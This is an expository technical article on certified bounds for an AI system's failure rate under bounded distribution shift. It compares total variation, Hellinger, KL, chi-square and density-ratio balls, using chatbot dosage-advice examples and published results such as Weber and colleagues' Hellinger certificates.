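# Worst-case failure rates when the input distribution may shift by a bounded amount

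## What a bound on the failure rate under shift says

A bound on the failure rate under distribution shift is an upper limit on how often a system fails when its inputs in use differ from its test inputs by no more than a stated amount. Statisticians and operations researchers developed the underlying idea, distributional robustness, for decisions that depend on uncertain quantities such as next season's demand. Machine-learning researchers later applied it to classifiers and other trained models.

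A chatbot's developer might draw 10,000 prompts at random from those that users sent last month, run the chatbot on each, and ask reviewers to mark the replies that contain dangerous medical advice. If they mark 100, the failure rate is 1%, but that figure describes only last month's prompts. The mix of prompts changes if a school term then begins, or if a newspaper prints a trick for getting round the chatbot's refusals.

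The distribution from which the developer drew the prompts is the reference distribution, P. The inputs on which the system fails form the failure set, A, and the failure rate is p = P(A). (If the chatbot picks its words partly at random, the same prompt can succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday. A then consists of prompt-reply pairs, and P is a distribution over such pairs.) Next month's prompts follow a shifted distribution, Q, under which the chatbot fails at the rate Q(A). Nobody knows Q beforehand, so the analyst chooses a distance D between distributions and a radius r, and computes the worst-case failure rate:

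sup { Q(A) : D(Q, P) ≤ r }

The supremum, sup, is the largest value that Q(A) takes, or comes arbitrarily close to, over all distributions Q no farther than r from P. These distributions make up a ball around P. Papers on optimization usually call this ball an "ambiguity set" or "uncertainty set".

A certificate is a proved upper bound on the worst-case failure rate. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the general form, in which the average loss under every Q within distance ρ of P is at most a number that depends only on ρ and P. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the average loss is the failure rate.

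Such a bound is useful because a low failure rate can hide inputs on which the system does very badly. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, observe that a shift can make such inputs much more common, especially when someone causes it deliberately, as people who write "jailbreak" prompts do. Shifts also happen without anyone intending them. In a covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency while the relation of outcome to input stays fixed, as when more users ask about medicines. In a conditional shift, the relation itself changes, as when new research overturns a dosage guideline and a reply that used to be correct becomes dangerous.

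### Re-weighting inputs and altering them

The distances in use fall into two families, f-divergences and Wasserstein distances. Suppose an adversary picks Q to maximize the failure rate. A bound on an f-divergence allows the adversary to change how often each input occurs, whereas a bound on a Wasserstein distance allows changes to the inputs themselves.

P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of an input x before and after the shift, and the density ratio L(x) = Q(x)/P(x) is the factor by which the shift multiplies the frequency of x. An f-divergence is the average Σ P(x) f(L(x)), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum. If Q equals P, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), a survey of the field, lists the choices of f that give the common f-divergences.

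For example, if 10% of inputs fail under P and 20% fail under Q, the shift doubles the frequency of failing inputs and multiplies the frequency of the others by 8/9.

| Distance | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation (TV) | largest value of Q(B) − P(B) over all events B | 0.10 |
| Hellinger (H) | H² = 1 − Σ √(P(x) Q(x)) | 0.100 |
| KL divergence | Σ Q(x) ln L(x) | 0.044 nats |
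| Chi-square | Σ P(x) (L(x) − 1)² | 0.111 |
| Rényi, order α | ln( Σ P(x) L(x)ᵅ ) / (α − 1) | 0.105 for α = 2 |
| Density ratio bound | largest value of L(x) | 2 |

The first, third and fourth rows are f-divergences. Hellinger distance is the square root of an f-divergence, and a Rényi divergence of any order other than 1 is a rescaled f-divergence. As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes KL. As α grows, it gives more weight to large ratios, until only the largest counts. That limit is equivalent to the density ratio bound, under which a cap of 2 lets any failure rate at most double. The order of the arguments matters for some rows. Swapping P and Q in the example changes the KL divergence from 0.044 to 0.037. A radius of 0.1 therefore allows a different amount of shift under each distance, and a bound cannot be interpreted unless it names the distance.

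An adversary that only wants to maximize the failure rate should multiply the probability of every failing prompt by the same factor. Because f is convex, uneven factors inside A would use more of the budget without increasing Q(A). When some errors are more serious than others, the worst-case distribution concentrates further on the serious ones. In the 2020 paper *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, an adversary with a KL budget reweights the labels of a training set, starting from uniform weights and soon giving a small fraction of difficult labels nearly twice the average weight.

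KL and chi-square divergence are infinite whenever Q gives positive probability to inputs that have probability zero under P, so a kind of prompt that had no chance of occurring last month keeps probability zero at every finite radius. Total variation and Hellinger distance stay finite in that case, so their balls include distributions that give such inputs a limited amount of probability. Kuhn and colleagues note that much of the literature on total variation excludes these distributions by requiring Q to stay within the support of P.

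A Wasserstein distance starts from a ground metric, c(x, y), the cost of changing input x into input y. For prompts this might be the number of words replaced. A coupling π is a joint distribution whose first coordinate follows P and whose second follows Q. It serves as a plan for moving probability, and π(x, y) is the amount that goes from x to y. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

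W(P, Q) = min over couplings π of Σ c(x, y) π(x, y)

Kuhn and colleagues picture P and Q as two piles of sand, and W is the least work needed to shovel one into the shape of the other. In the two-outcome example, 10% of the probability has to move from passing to failing inputs. If a passing prompt is three words away from a failing one, W is 0.3 words. If it is one word away, W is 0.1. The failure rate rises by the same amount in both cases. Every figure in the table also stays the same, because an f-divergence doesn't depend on how close the failures are to ordinary inputs.

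Each family handles some real changes badly. A camera that renders every photograph one shade brighter may produce no image that occurred before. Total variation and Hellinger distance are then at their maximum of 1 and KL is infinite, while the Wasserstein distance is tiny. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, chose transport costs because two models can produce the same samples with high probability and still have infinite KL divergence. Wasserstein distance, however, can be large for a modest re-weighting of the inputs. If Portuguese prompts go from 1% to 5% of the total and nothing else changes, the total variation is only 0.04. But a transport plan has to turn English prompts into Portuguese ones, and if that means replacing twenty words in each, the average transport cost is 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 words per prompt. A shift that replaces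 a single word in four fifths of all prompts can have the same transport cost.

### A weak adversary

The adversary in these definitions is a figure of speech, and it is weaker than the attackers security researchers usually consider. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) compares two adversaries that both see the model. The first also sees an individual test point and perturbs it within a fixed limit, while the second sees the data distribution and replaces it with a nearby one. The second adversary's limit applies to the shift as a whole, so it can change a few inputs a lot only if it leaves the rest nearly unchanged.

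At radius zero the ball contains P and nothing else, and the worst-case failure rate is p, the ordinary average. As the radius grows the bound rises towards the guarantee one would need against somebody free to submit any input. Such a person needs a single failing input and can send it every time, so the failure rate is 100% unless A is empty. To show that A is empty one would have to examine every possible input or reason about all of them at once. The research organisation Alignment Research Center, in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, points out that the input space may be too large for any search to uncover all catastrophic behaviour. A bound over a ball asks for less than that. (With KL the upper end needs a qualification: if P gives A no probability at all, the bound stays at zero for every finite radius, even though failing inputs exist.)

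The budget r can be read as the fraction of data that comes from an arbitrary source, as in Peter Huber's contamination model from robust statistics. The total variation distance from the clean distribution is then at most r. Suppose attackers send 0.5% of next month's prompts while everybody else writes as before. The chatbot's overall failure rate can rise from 1% to at most 1.5%, even if every attack succeeds, though the failure rate among the attackers' prompts could still be 100%.

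### Why the bound exceeds the rate that users meet

A certificate can be correct and still lie far above the failure rate in use. One reason is that the supremum may be too hard to compute exactly, so a provable upper bound takes its place. Many Wasserstein certificates require a constant that limits how fast the model's output can change as its input changes. For common neural networks, the exact constant is NP-hard to compute, so no known method computes it efficiently in general. Substituting a larger constant gives a larger bound, and Weber and colleagues report that for large networks such bounds often become intractable or uninformative. Their Hellinger bound avoids the constant and shrinks to the true average loss as the radius goes to zero. It equals the supremum when the loss is always 0 or 1, but can exceed it for other losses.

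The test sample adds its own error, because the developer observed 100 failures in 10,000 prompts but does not know the true rate p. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one, allows p to be as high as 2.2% at 95% confidence. An exact binomial calculation gives about 1.2%. The allowance for shift has to start from one of these upper limits, not the observed 1%. Centring the ball on the sample itself would not avoid this problem. As Weber and colleagues explain, any continuous distribution is at Hellinger distance 1 from a finite sample, so a smaller ball would exclude all the continuous distributions that real inputs may follow. If the true probability of failure is far below one in n, a test of n inputs will almost always show no failures, and Wu and Hilton stress that such a result cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one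 of 10⁻²⁰. At 95% confidence, zero failures in 10,000 prompts support an upper limit no lower than about 0.03%.

The remaining excess arises because the ball contains shifts that never happen, and neither better algebra nor more data removes it. The Portuguese users moved the distribution by 0.04 in total variation. The ball of that radius also contains a distribution in which the extra 4% consists entirely of failing prompts, so the bound is 5%. If the chatbot fails equally often in both languages, the real rate stays at 1%. It reaches 5% only if all the added Portuguese prompts fail. A developer who knows that this is not the case can justify a narrower set of distributions, but otherwise has to accept the 5%. The real rate can also exceed the bound if Q lies outside the ball, because the certificate doesn't cover such distributions.

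### When a true bound is of no use

A bound is vacuous if it is true but adds nothing to what was already known, such as "at most 100%". Papers on certification often treat proving a non-vacuous bound as the achievement, and for a large neural network it can be a real one. But an operator has a tolerance to meet. If the tolerance is one failure in a thousand, a certified bound of 5% is fifty times too high. The chatbot may still be safe, since its real failure rate may be far lower than 5%, but the bound does not justify releasing it.

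Tolerances can be much stricter than that. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, note that even rare bad behaviour will occur when users query a model billions of times a day. At one billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a thousand means a million failures a day. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. At the lower end of that range, the same traffic would produce about one failure a day. A bound in total variation is almost useless here because it adds its radius to p. If p is one in a million and the radius is 0.01, the bound is about 1%, ten thousand times the measured rate.

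The analyst can also start from the tolerance and solve for the shift. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define the stability of a system as the smallest shift, measured in KL divergence, that raises its average loss to a chosen threshold. For a failure rate, this is the stability radius. In the two-outcome example, with p at 10% and a tolerance of 20%, it is 0.044 nats. Namkoong and colleagues argue that engineers can name a tolerable loss more easily than a plausible size of shift. That seems right, but engineers must still judge whether 0.044 nats is a large shift.

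### From an inventory problem to a fixed system

Kuhn and colleagues credit the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must order stock before knowing the demand. The stochastic programs that George Dantzig and others had introduced three years earlier required a full probability distribution for demand. Scarf assumed only the mean and variance of demand, and looked for the order that does best under the least favourable distribution with those two values. In 1973 Allen Soyster dropped probabilities and planned for the worst value in a set. His method, robust optimization, attracted little attention until the late 1990s. It can be too cautious because it treats every value in the set alike, however improbable.

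Distributions with the same mean and variance can have very different shapes, so a set like Scarf's contains many that ample data would rule out. For this reason, Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues in 2013, and others soon after, used balls around a reference distribution. An analyst can shrink the radius of such a ball as data accumulate. The newsvendor literature also moved to balls. *Distributionally Robust Newsvendor with Moment Constraints* (2020) describes work that replaces the mean and variance, which are hard to estimate in practice, with a Wasserstein ball.

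Most of this work, in both inventory control and machine learning, is about choosing an order quantity, a model's parameters, or some other decision. It nests a maximization over distributions inside a minimization over decisions. In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018), for example, the trained model has lower losses on difficult subpopulations but somewhat worse average performance. A bound on the failure rate of a finished system involves only the inner maximization, which Kuhn and colleagues call nature's subproblem. Blanchet and Murthy solve it for an insurer's probability of ruin, and Weber and colleagues solve it for trained classifiers that they treat as black boxes.

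An engineer who trains with a badly chosen radius gets a poor model, sees this on held-out data, and tries another value. An evaluator's choice of radius directly affects the reported failure rate, but the evaluator can't check it this way because the test sample from P contains no information about how far Q will be from P.

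## One shift measured by five divergences

Even an evaluator who knew the exact size of the coming shift would get very different bounds from different divergences. Suppose requests to convert an adult's drug dose into a child's make up 1% of a chatbot's test prompts and 10% of next month's traffic. The mix of prompts within this group stays the same, as does the mix within all other prompts. The evaluator can measure the shift by total variation, Hellinger distance, KL divergence, chi-square divergence or density ratio, and set the radius to the result. If the chatbot fails on one test prompt in 10,000, the five worst-case failure rates range from 0.1% to 9%.

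### Reducing the ball to two outcomes

The distributions in a ball around P are defined over all possible prompts, but a failure rate depends only on the probability of A. For any Q in the ball, let q = Q(A). Merging all failing prompts into one outcome, "fail", and all the others into "not fail" reduces P to the pair (p, 1 − p) and Q to (q, 1 − q).

Merging can't increase an f-divergence (the data-processing inequality). It replaces the density ratios within each group with their average, and because f is convex, f of an average is at most the average of f. If D₂(q, p) is the divergence between the two pairs, then D₂(q, p) ≤ D(Q, P) ≤ r, so q cannot exceed the largest value that satisfies D₂(q, p) ≤ r.

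As long as p is positive, some Q in the ball reaches that value. To build it, multiply P(x) by q/p for every x in A and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) for every other x. Each group then has a single density ratio, merging changes nothing, and D(Q, P) equals D₂(q, p). The worst-case failure rate is therefore exactly

max { q : D₂(q, p) ≤ r }

The same argument covers a cap on the density ratio, since an average of ratios never exceeds the largest of them.

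Hu, Hong and So (2013), in *Ambiguous Probabilistic Programs*, derived this result by Lagrangian duality for balls that combine several f-divergences with limits on the density ratio. The worst case depends on the system only through p. They conclude that a design with the lowest failure probability under P also has the lowest worst-case probability, whichever divergence and radius the analyst picks. Designers can therefore ignore the ball and minimize p. The bound is less useful to evaluators, because it contains no information about the system beyond p. Two chatbots with the same p get the same bound, even if one fails only on dosage prompts and the other fails equally often on all kinds. After the shift, the first fails ten times as often as before, while the second's failure rate doesn't change.

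### The five formulas

Writing out D₂ for each distance and solving for q gives the following results. Every formula stops at 1.

| Distance and radius | Condition on q | Worst-case failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, e | q − p ≤ e | p + e |
| Hellinger, r | √(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)) ≥ 1 − r² | sin²(arcsin √p + arccos(1 − r²)) |
| KL, r | q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ r | largest q that meets the condition |
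| Chi-square, r | (q − p)² / (p(1 − p)) ≤ r | p + √(r p(1 − p)) |
| Density ratio, k | q ≤ kp | kp |

The Hellinger formula comes from substituting p = sin²a and q = sin²b, which turns the left side of the condition into cos(b − a). The radius r therefore limits the difference between a and b to arccos(1 − r²). Weber and colleagues base their certificate on the same geometry for whole distributions, where √P and √Q are unit vectors with inner product 1 − H².

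The KL condition has no closed-form solution, but its left side increases as q moves from p towards 1, so bisection can find it numerically.

The general tool for such calculations comes from Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2011), in *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*, the working version of their 2013 article on divergence balls. They replace the maximization over distributions by a minimization over two numbers, λ ≥ 0 and η. For a failure rate it reads

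min over λ, η of: η + rλ + λ [ p f\*((1 − η)/λ) + (1 − p) f\*(−η/λ) ]

where f\*(s), the conjugate of f, is the largest value of st − f(t) over t ≥ 0. Every choice of λ and η gives a valid upper bound, so an analyst who stops the minimization early still has a certificate. For chi-square, f\*(s) = s + s²/4 as long as s is at least −2. The best η is then p, which leaves p + rλ + p(1 − p)/(4λ), and the best λ turns this into p + √(r p(1 − p)). The product p(1 − p) is the variance of an indicator that equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

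Much of the literature uses these formulas in the opposite direction. A chance constraint requires that something bad happen with at most a stated probability, for example that a portfolio miss its target return at most 5% of the time. Jiang and Guan (2013) proved in *Data-driven Chance Constrained Stochastic Program* that such a constraint holds under every distribution in a divergence ball exactly when an ordinary chance constraint with a lower limit holds under P. With total variation, the limit falls from ε to ε − e. (Their radius for this distance is 2e because they don't halve the sum of the differences between the two distributions.) With KL, the old and new limits satisfy the two-outcome equation in the table. Hu and colleagues derive the limit ε/k for a density ratio of at most k.

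### A kind of prompt that becomes ten times as common

In the dosage example, the density ratio is 10 for dosage prompts and 10/11 for all others. The total variation is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. The chi-square divergence is 0.01 × 9² + 0.99 × (1/11)² = 0.818. The table below sets each radius equal to the size of the shift. The bottom row gives the highest failure rate that this particular shift can cause.

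| Distance | Size of the shift | p = 5% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.00001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.09 | 14.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Hellinger | 0.156 | 18.7% | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| KL | 0.144 nats | 20.3% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Chi-square | 0.818 | 24.7% | 0.91% | 0.029% |
| Density ratio | 10 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Highest possible rate | | 13.6% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

At p = 0.01%, the shift causes the most harm if every failing prompt is a dosage prompt. The failure rate then rises tenfold, to 0.1%, which equals the density ratio bound. The chi-square bound is nine times this rate, the KL bound thirty times and the total variation bound ninety times.

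Each ball is just large enough to contain the real shift, so all of this excess comes from other distributions in the ball. At p = 0.01%, the worst distribution in the total variation ball makes failing prompts 901 times as common. The factor is 527 for Hellinger, 305 for KL and 91 for chi-square. The real shift makes no prompt more than ten times as common. An evaluator who knew which kind of prompt would become more common could test that kind separately and wouldn't need a ball.

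At p = 5% the order of the five bounds reverses. The total variation bound is now nearly exact, and the density ratio bound is the loosest. Dosage prompts make up only 1% of the test prompts, so at least four fifths of the failures must be on other prompts, which become slightly less frequent after the shift. The highest possible failure rate is therefore 10% from the dosage prompts plus 4% × 10/11 from the rest, or about 13.6%. The density ratio bound, with its cap of 10, allows every failure to become ten times as frequent, which gives 50%.

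An analyst who can defend limits on several distances may use the smallest of the resulting bounds. No tighter bound is possible, because the two-ratio distribution built earlier reaches this one while satisfying all the limits. Hu and colleagues also consider the case where the density ratio must stay between a lower limit a and an upper limit b. The inputs that pass then keep a probability of at least a(1 − p), so the failure rate can't exceed 1 − a(1 − p). With a = 10/11 and b = 10, the smaller of bp and 1 − a(1 − p) equals the bottom row of the table in every column.

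Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, found a similar reversal for continuous quantities. They took 25 normal distributions with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. For each distance, they searched for the normal distribution P at the center of the smallest ball containing all 25. They then asked how low the failure rate under P must be to guarantee a rate of at most 1% under every distribution in the ball. With a cap on the density ratio, which they call the relative variation distance, 0.49% is enough. With chi-square, the rate must be 0.03%. They report a limit of zero for total variation, Hellinger and KL, although the two-outcome equation puts the KL limit near 2 × 10⁻¹¹, which is too low for any test to confirm. The density ratio allows the highest failure rate under P when the tolerance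 is below 40%, and the other distances allow more at larger tolerances.

In a second experiment, Heinlein and colleagues simulated a controller that has to keep a moving object within limits while random disturbances push it. They designed the controller for disturbances spread evenly over a square, then drew them only from the square's four corners, which made the corner regions four times as likely. The bound on the average violation rate rose from about 0.2% to 0.8%, and the simulated rates were slightly below it. The bound was this close because they chose the shift as a likely worst case, putting the extra probability on the large disturbances that push the object past its limits. If they had moved the disturbances towards the centre of the square, the same bound would have been far too cautious.

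The density ratio has a drawback that the prompt example doesn't show. If Q is a normal distribution with a larger standard deviation than P, the ratio has no upper limit. Heinlein and colleagues therefore had to start from a wide P, with a standard deviation of 2.03, whereas the other distances led to values between 1.48 and 1.75. In *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019) call a cap on the ratio untenable in many cases because it forces the tail of Q to fall off at least as fast as that of P. They prefer Rényi divergences, which limit large ratios without capping them.

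Heinlein and colleagues answer that the analyst is free to choose P. A chatbot's developer has some of this freedom too. If dosage prompts made up 5% of the test set, a rise to 10% would mean a density ratio of 2. The developer would have to measure p on that new test set, where it may be higher. The bound still improves unless all the failures are dosage prompts.

### What a safer system gains

Between the last two columns of the table of bounds, the measured failure rate falls by a factor of 1,000. The density ratio bound falls by the same factor and the chi-square bound by a factor of 32. The KL bound falls by more than half, the Hellinger bound falls by about a tenth, and the total variation bound barely changes.

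The cause is how f grows. To raise the probability of A from p to q, an adversary must multiply it by L = q/p, which uses p f(L) of the budget. Since p = q/L, this equals q f(L)/L, so each unit of probability that ends up on A uses f(L)/L of the budget. (Lowering the probability of the other inputs also uses some of the budget, but that amount depends very little on p when p is small.) A safer system has a smaller p, so the adversary needs a larger L to reach the same q. The bound therefore improves only to the extent that f(L)/L increases with L.

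For total variation, the divergence needed per unit of q is 0.45 at L = 10 and approaches 0.5 as L grows, so making a very rare failure common takes hardly more divergence than making a fairly rare one common. Squared Hellinger distance also levels off at 0.5, though more slowly. For KL the figure is ln L, which is 2.3 at L = 10 and 13.8 at L = 1,000,000. For chi-square it is about L, so reaching q takes a divergence of about q²/p. Setting this equal to r gives q ≈ √(rp), which explains the square root. A cap of k on the density ratio allows every L up to k and none above it, so the highest reachable q is always proportional to p.

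Birrell and colleagues describe the weakness of KL in another way. KL limits only the mean of the logarithm of the density ratio, so the ratio itself can be enormous on a small set of inputs.

If an operator demands a failure rate of at most 0.1% after the dosage shift, the density-ratio bound allows the chatbot to fail on at most one test prompt in 10,000. About 30,000 test prompts without a failure would establish this at 95% confidence. The chi-square bound requires a rate of at most 1.2 in a million, and therefore about 2.5 million prompts without a failure. The KL bound requires a rate below 10⁻⁶⁶, which no test could establish. Under total variation or Hellinger distance, no positive failure rate is low enough, because the bounds never fall below 9.0% and 4.8%, respectively.

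KL is much more usable when the tolerance is high and the radius is small. Hu and colleagues calculate that, for a tolerance of 5%, the permitted rate under P is 2.5% at a radius of 0.01 nats, 0.27% at 0.1 nats, and 4 × 10⁻¹¹ at 1 nat. The dosage shift, at 0.144 nats, is in the range where the permitted rate falls steeply.

### Failures that have probability zero under P

If P gives A zero probability, the adversary has nothing to scale up, and the bound depends on whether Q may contain inputs that never occur under P. Ben-Tal and colleagues adopt the convention that each unit of probability Q places on such inputs adds the limit of f(L)/L, as L goes to infinity, to the divergence. This limit is the divergence per unit of probability from the previous calculation, taken at an infinite density ratio. It is 0.5 for total variation and squared Hellinger distance, and infinite for KL and chi-square.

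A total variation ball of radius 0.09 therefore contains a distribution that takes 91% of its probability from P and puts the other 9% on new, failing inputs. The bound is 9.0% even though p is zero. In the Hellinger ball, the new inputs can have probability q as long as √(1 − q) ≥ 1 − r². The largest such q is r²(2 − r²), which is 4.8% for the dosage radius. With chi-square or a density ratio, as with KL, the bound is zero at every finite radius.

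The zero bound does not cover new kinds of input. Suppose somebody publishes a new way to get around the chatbot's refusals, one that had no chance of occurring in the test. It then accounts for 1% of traffic and always works. The failure rate is 1%, while all three balls give a bound of zero. The bounds are still true because the new distribution Q lies outside all three balls, but someone reading "0% within a KL radius of 0.144" could easily miss that new kinds of input are excluded. In total variation, the same shift has size 0.01 and the bound is 1%, which equals the actual failure rate.

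The order of the arguments also matters. Ben-Tal and colleagues list versions of KL and chi-square divergence with P and Q exchanged, and a new input adds only a finite amount to either one. The dosage shift measures 0.071 nats under the exchanged KL divergence, and the bound at p = 0 is 1 − e^(−0.071), or 6.9%. An analyst who knows only that a certificate uses KL can't tell whether it covers new inputs.

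Hu and colleagues are among those who exclude new inputs by assumption, even for total variation. The worst-case rate then jumps from zero when p is exactly zero to slightly over 9% when p is one in a trillion. Jiang and Guan point out that an analyst can always alter an estimated density slightly so that it is positive everywhere, for example by spreading each observation into a small bell curve. Formally, P then has no unseen inputs, but the bound depends on how much probability the analyst gave to the previously unseen ones. If the new trick gets one in a billion, the bound at the dosage radius is 0.96% with KL, 0.003% with chi-square and 0.000001% with the density ratio, and no test of realistic size could show whether one in a billion was the right figure.

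A test of 10,000 prompts with no failures gives only an upper limit on p, about 0.03%. With p at that limit, the five bounds for the dosage shift are 9.0%, 5.6%, 3.7%, 1.6% and 0.3%, in the order of the table. The last three are no longer zero, but they cover only failures that P could have produced.

An analyst can also limit the two kinds of change separately. Suppose at most a share δ of next month's inputs is new in kind, and the density ratio of the remainder to P is at most k. Even if every new input fails, the failure rate is at most (1 − δ)kp + δ. For p = 0.01%, k = 10 and δ = 0.1%, the bound is 0.2%, half from each source. Making the chatbot safer on familiar prompts lowers only the first term.

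## Hellinger certificates for image and text classifiers

The two-outcome formulas apply when every output either fails or passes. Many classifiers are also scored with a graded loss, which is higher for a confident mistake than for a less confident one. For any loss between 0 and a maximum M, Weber and colleagues found a Hellinger bound that uses only the mean and variance of the loss under P. An evaluator can estimate both by running the model on a test set, without access to its weights. The idea comes from quantum chemistry, which uses Gram matrices to bound the expected value of a measured quantity.

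### A determinant that cannot be negative

The proof uses √P and √Q, the unit vectors whose coordinates are the square roots of the probabilities. Their inner product is 1 − H², which equals u = 1 − r² when Q is at distance r from P. The mean of a function g under P is also an inner product, that of √P with g√P, the vector obtained by multiplying each coordinate of √P by g(x).

Let g be M minus the loss, m its mean under P, and σ² its variance, which is also the variance of the loss. The inner products of √Q, √P and g√P form a 3-by-3 Gram matrix:

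| | √Q | √P | g√P |
|---|---|---|---|
| √Q | 1 | u | z |
| √P | u | 1 | m |
| g√P | z | m | m² + σ² |

Only z is unknown. The determinant of a Gram matrix is the squared volume of the box that the three vectors span, so it cannot be negative. Here it equals (1 − u²)σ² − (z − um)², which means that z is at least um − σ√(1 − u²). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then links z to the mean of g under Q, since z² ≤ m E_Q[g]. Together they give

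E_Q[g] ≥ (um − σ√(1 − u²))² / m

A lower limit on the mean of g is an upper limit on the mean loss. With μ = M − m for the mean loss under P, expanding the square gives Theorem 2.2 of the paper:

sup E_Q[loss] ≤ μ + 2u√(1 − u²) σ + (1 − u²)(M − μ − σ²/(M − μ))

The supremum runs over the whole ball. The squaring step is valid only if um − σ√(1 − u²) is not negative, which limits the radius to

r² ≤ 1 − 1/√(1 + (M − μ)²/σ²)

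For a 0-1 loss, M is 1, μ is p and σ² is p(1 − p). The radius condition becomes r² ≤ 1 − √p, and the bound simplifies to sin²(arcsin √p + arccos(1 − r²)), the exact two-outcome formula. The bound is tight because both inequalities become equalities for the worst distribution. That distribution multiplies the probability of every failing input by one factor and that of every other input by another, so √Q lies in the plane of √P and g√P, and the box spanned by the three has zero volume.

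If the loss takes several values below M, the two inequalities cannot both hold with equality. Suppose the loss is 0 on 50% of inputs, 0.5 on 30% and 1 on 20%, so its mean is 0.35. At radius 0.2, the theorem gives an upper bound of 0.593 on the mean loss, and the exact worst case is 0.582.

The variance of the loss often matters more than this small excess. A model that loses exactly 0.2 on every input has a bound of 0.216 at radius 0.1. A model that loses 1 on a fifth of its inputs and 0 on the rest has the same mean, but its bound is 0.324, because an adversary can make the inputs it fails on more common. Weber and colleagues conclude that training for low variance also lowers the worst-case loss.

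### Sampling error when failures are rare

The theorem assumes that the evaluator knows μ and σ exactly. For a finite test set, Weber and colleagues replace each with an upper confidence limit. Hoeffding's inequality adds M√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) to the observed mean, and a similar inequality adds M√(2 ln(2/δ)/(n − 1)) to the observed standard deviation. Both limits hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, and the experiments use δ = 0.01. (At radius zero, the combined formula in the paper's main text returns the observed loss with no margin, so a term appears to be missing. The figures below follow the appendix, which substitutes the two limits into the theorem.)

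With 10,000 test inputs, the mean rises by 1.6 percentage points no matter how few failures the evaluator sees. Another method gives a smaller increase for a 0-1 loss. Because p determines the variance, the evaluator can put a single exact binomial limit on p into the two-outcome formula. The table compares the certificates at radius 0.1 and 99% confidence.

| Failures in 10,000 inputs | Observed rate taken as exact | Binomial limit | Hoeffding and variance limits |
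|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 5.7% | 6.3% | 8.2% |
| 1,000 | 20.0% | 20.9% | 22.4% |

The choice between the Hoeffding and binomial bounds makes little difference for a classifier that errs on a tenth of its inputs, but for one with no failures in the test, the certified worst-case failure rate is 4.5% with Hoeffding and 2.6% with the binomial bound. Hoeffding needs about 2.6 million inputs to reach a margin of 0.1 percentage points, whereas 4,600 inputs without a failure are enough for a binomial limit of 0.1%. Even with unlimited data, the certificate for a classifier with no test failures would be 2.0%, because a Hellinger ball of radius 0.1 allows the shifted distribution Q to place that much probability on new inputs that all fail.

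Weber and colleagues mention a version of Bennett's inequality as a possible improvement when the variance is low. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) shows the effect of a similar change in a method that lets a language model abstain when its confidence score is low and certifies that the remaining error stays below a target. For targets under 20%, the method certified 51 combinations of model, dataset and score with Hoeffding's inequality and 72 with Bernstein's, which is closely related to Bennett's. At looser targets, the method can certify more combinations with Hoeffding's.

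### ImageNet, reviews and colored digits

In 2022, Weber and colleagues described their certificates as the first of this kind to be non-vacuous for a problem as large as ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes. They tested EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet and DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes. For text, they tested BERT on Yelp reviews and DeBERTa on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The Yelp test had only 2,000 examples, so Hoeffding's margin alone was 3.6 points.

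The plots in these experiments show the bound over a range of radii rather than at a single chosen radius. The bound depends on the classifier only through its error rate, so the formula gives the curve for any model, including later ones. The values below do not account for sampling error.

| Error rate under P | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | Bound reaches 100% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
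| 1% | 5.7% | 14.0% | 25.4% | 53.7% | r = 0.95 |
| 5% | 12.9% | 23.8% | 36.9% | 66.0% | r = 0.88 |
| 15% | 26.4% | 39.7% | 54.0% | 81.1% | r = 0.78 |

All the bounds in the table are non-vacuous, including the 53.7% for a classifier that errs on 1% of its inputs.

The paper also certifies the AUC score, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Because AUC compares pairs of inputs, the certificate depends on how far the distribution of pairs can shift. If the positives and the negatives each shift by up to r, the pairs can shift by up to √(r²(2 − r²)), because the overlap of 1 − r² for each class is squared for the pairs. For example, a shift of 0.1 in each class becomes a shift of 0.141 for the pairs.

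To compare certificates with real errors, Weber and colleagues needed shifts whose size they could calculate. When only class frequencies change, the Hellinger distance depends on these frequencies alone, so they generated 100,000 random class distributions on CIFAR-10 and Yelp by thinning out classes, removing them or adding classes the model had never seen. All observed errors stayed within the certified limits, but with a clear gap. They attribute the gap to random draws possibly missing the worst class distribution, and to the certificate also covering shifts that change more than class frequencies. They add that with many classes, as in ImageNet, suitable class distributions are hard to sample.

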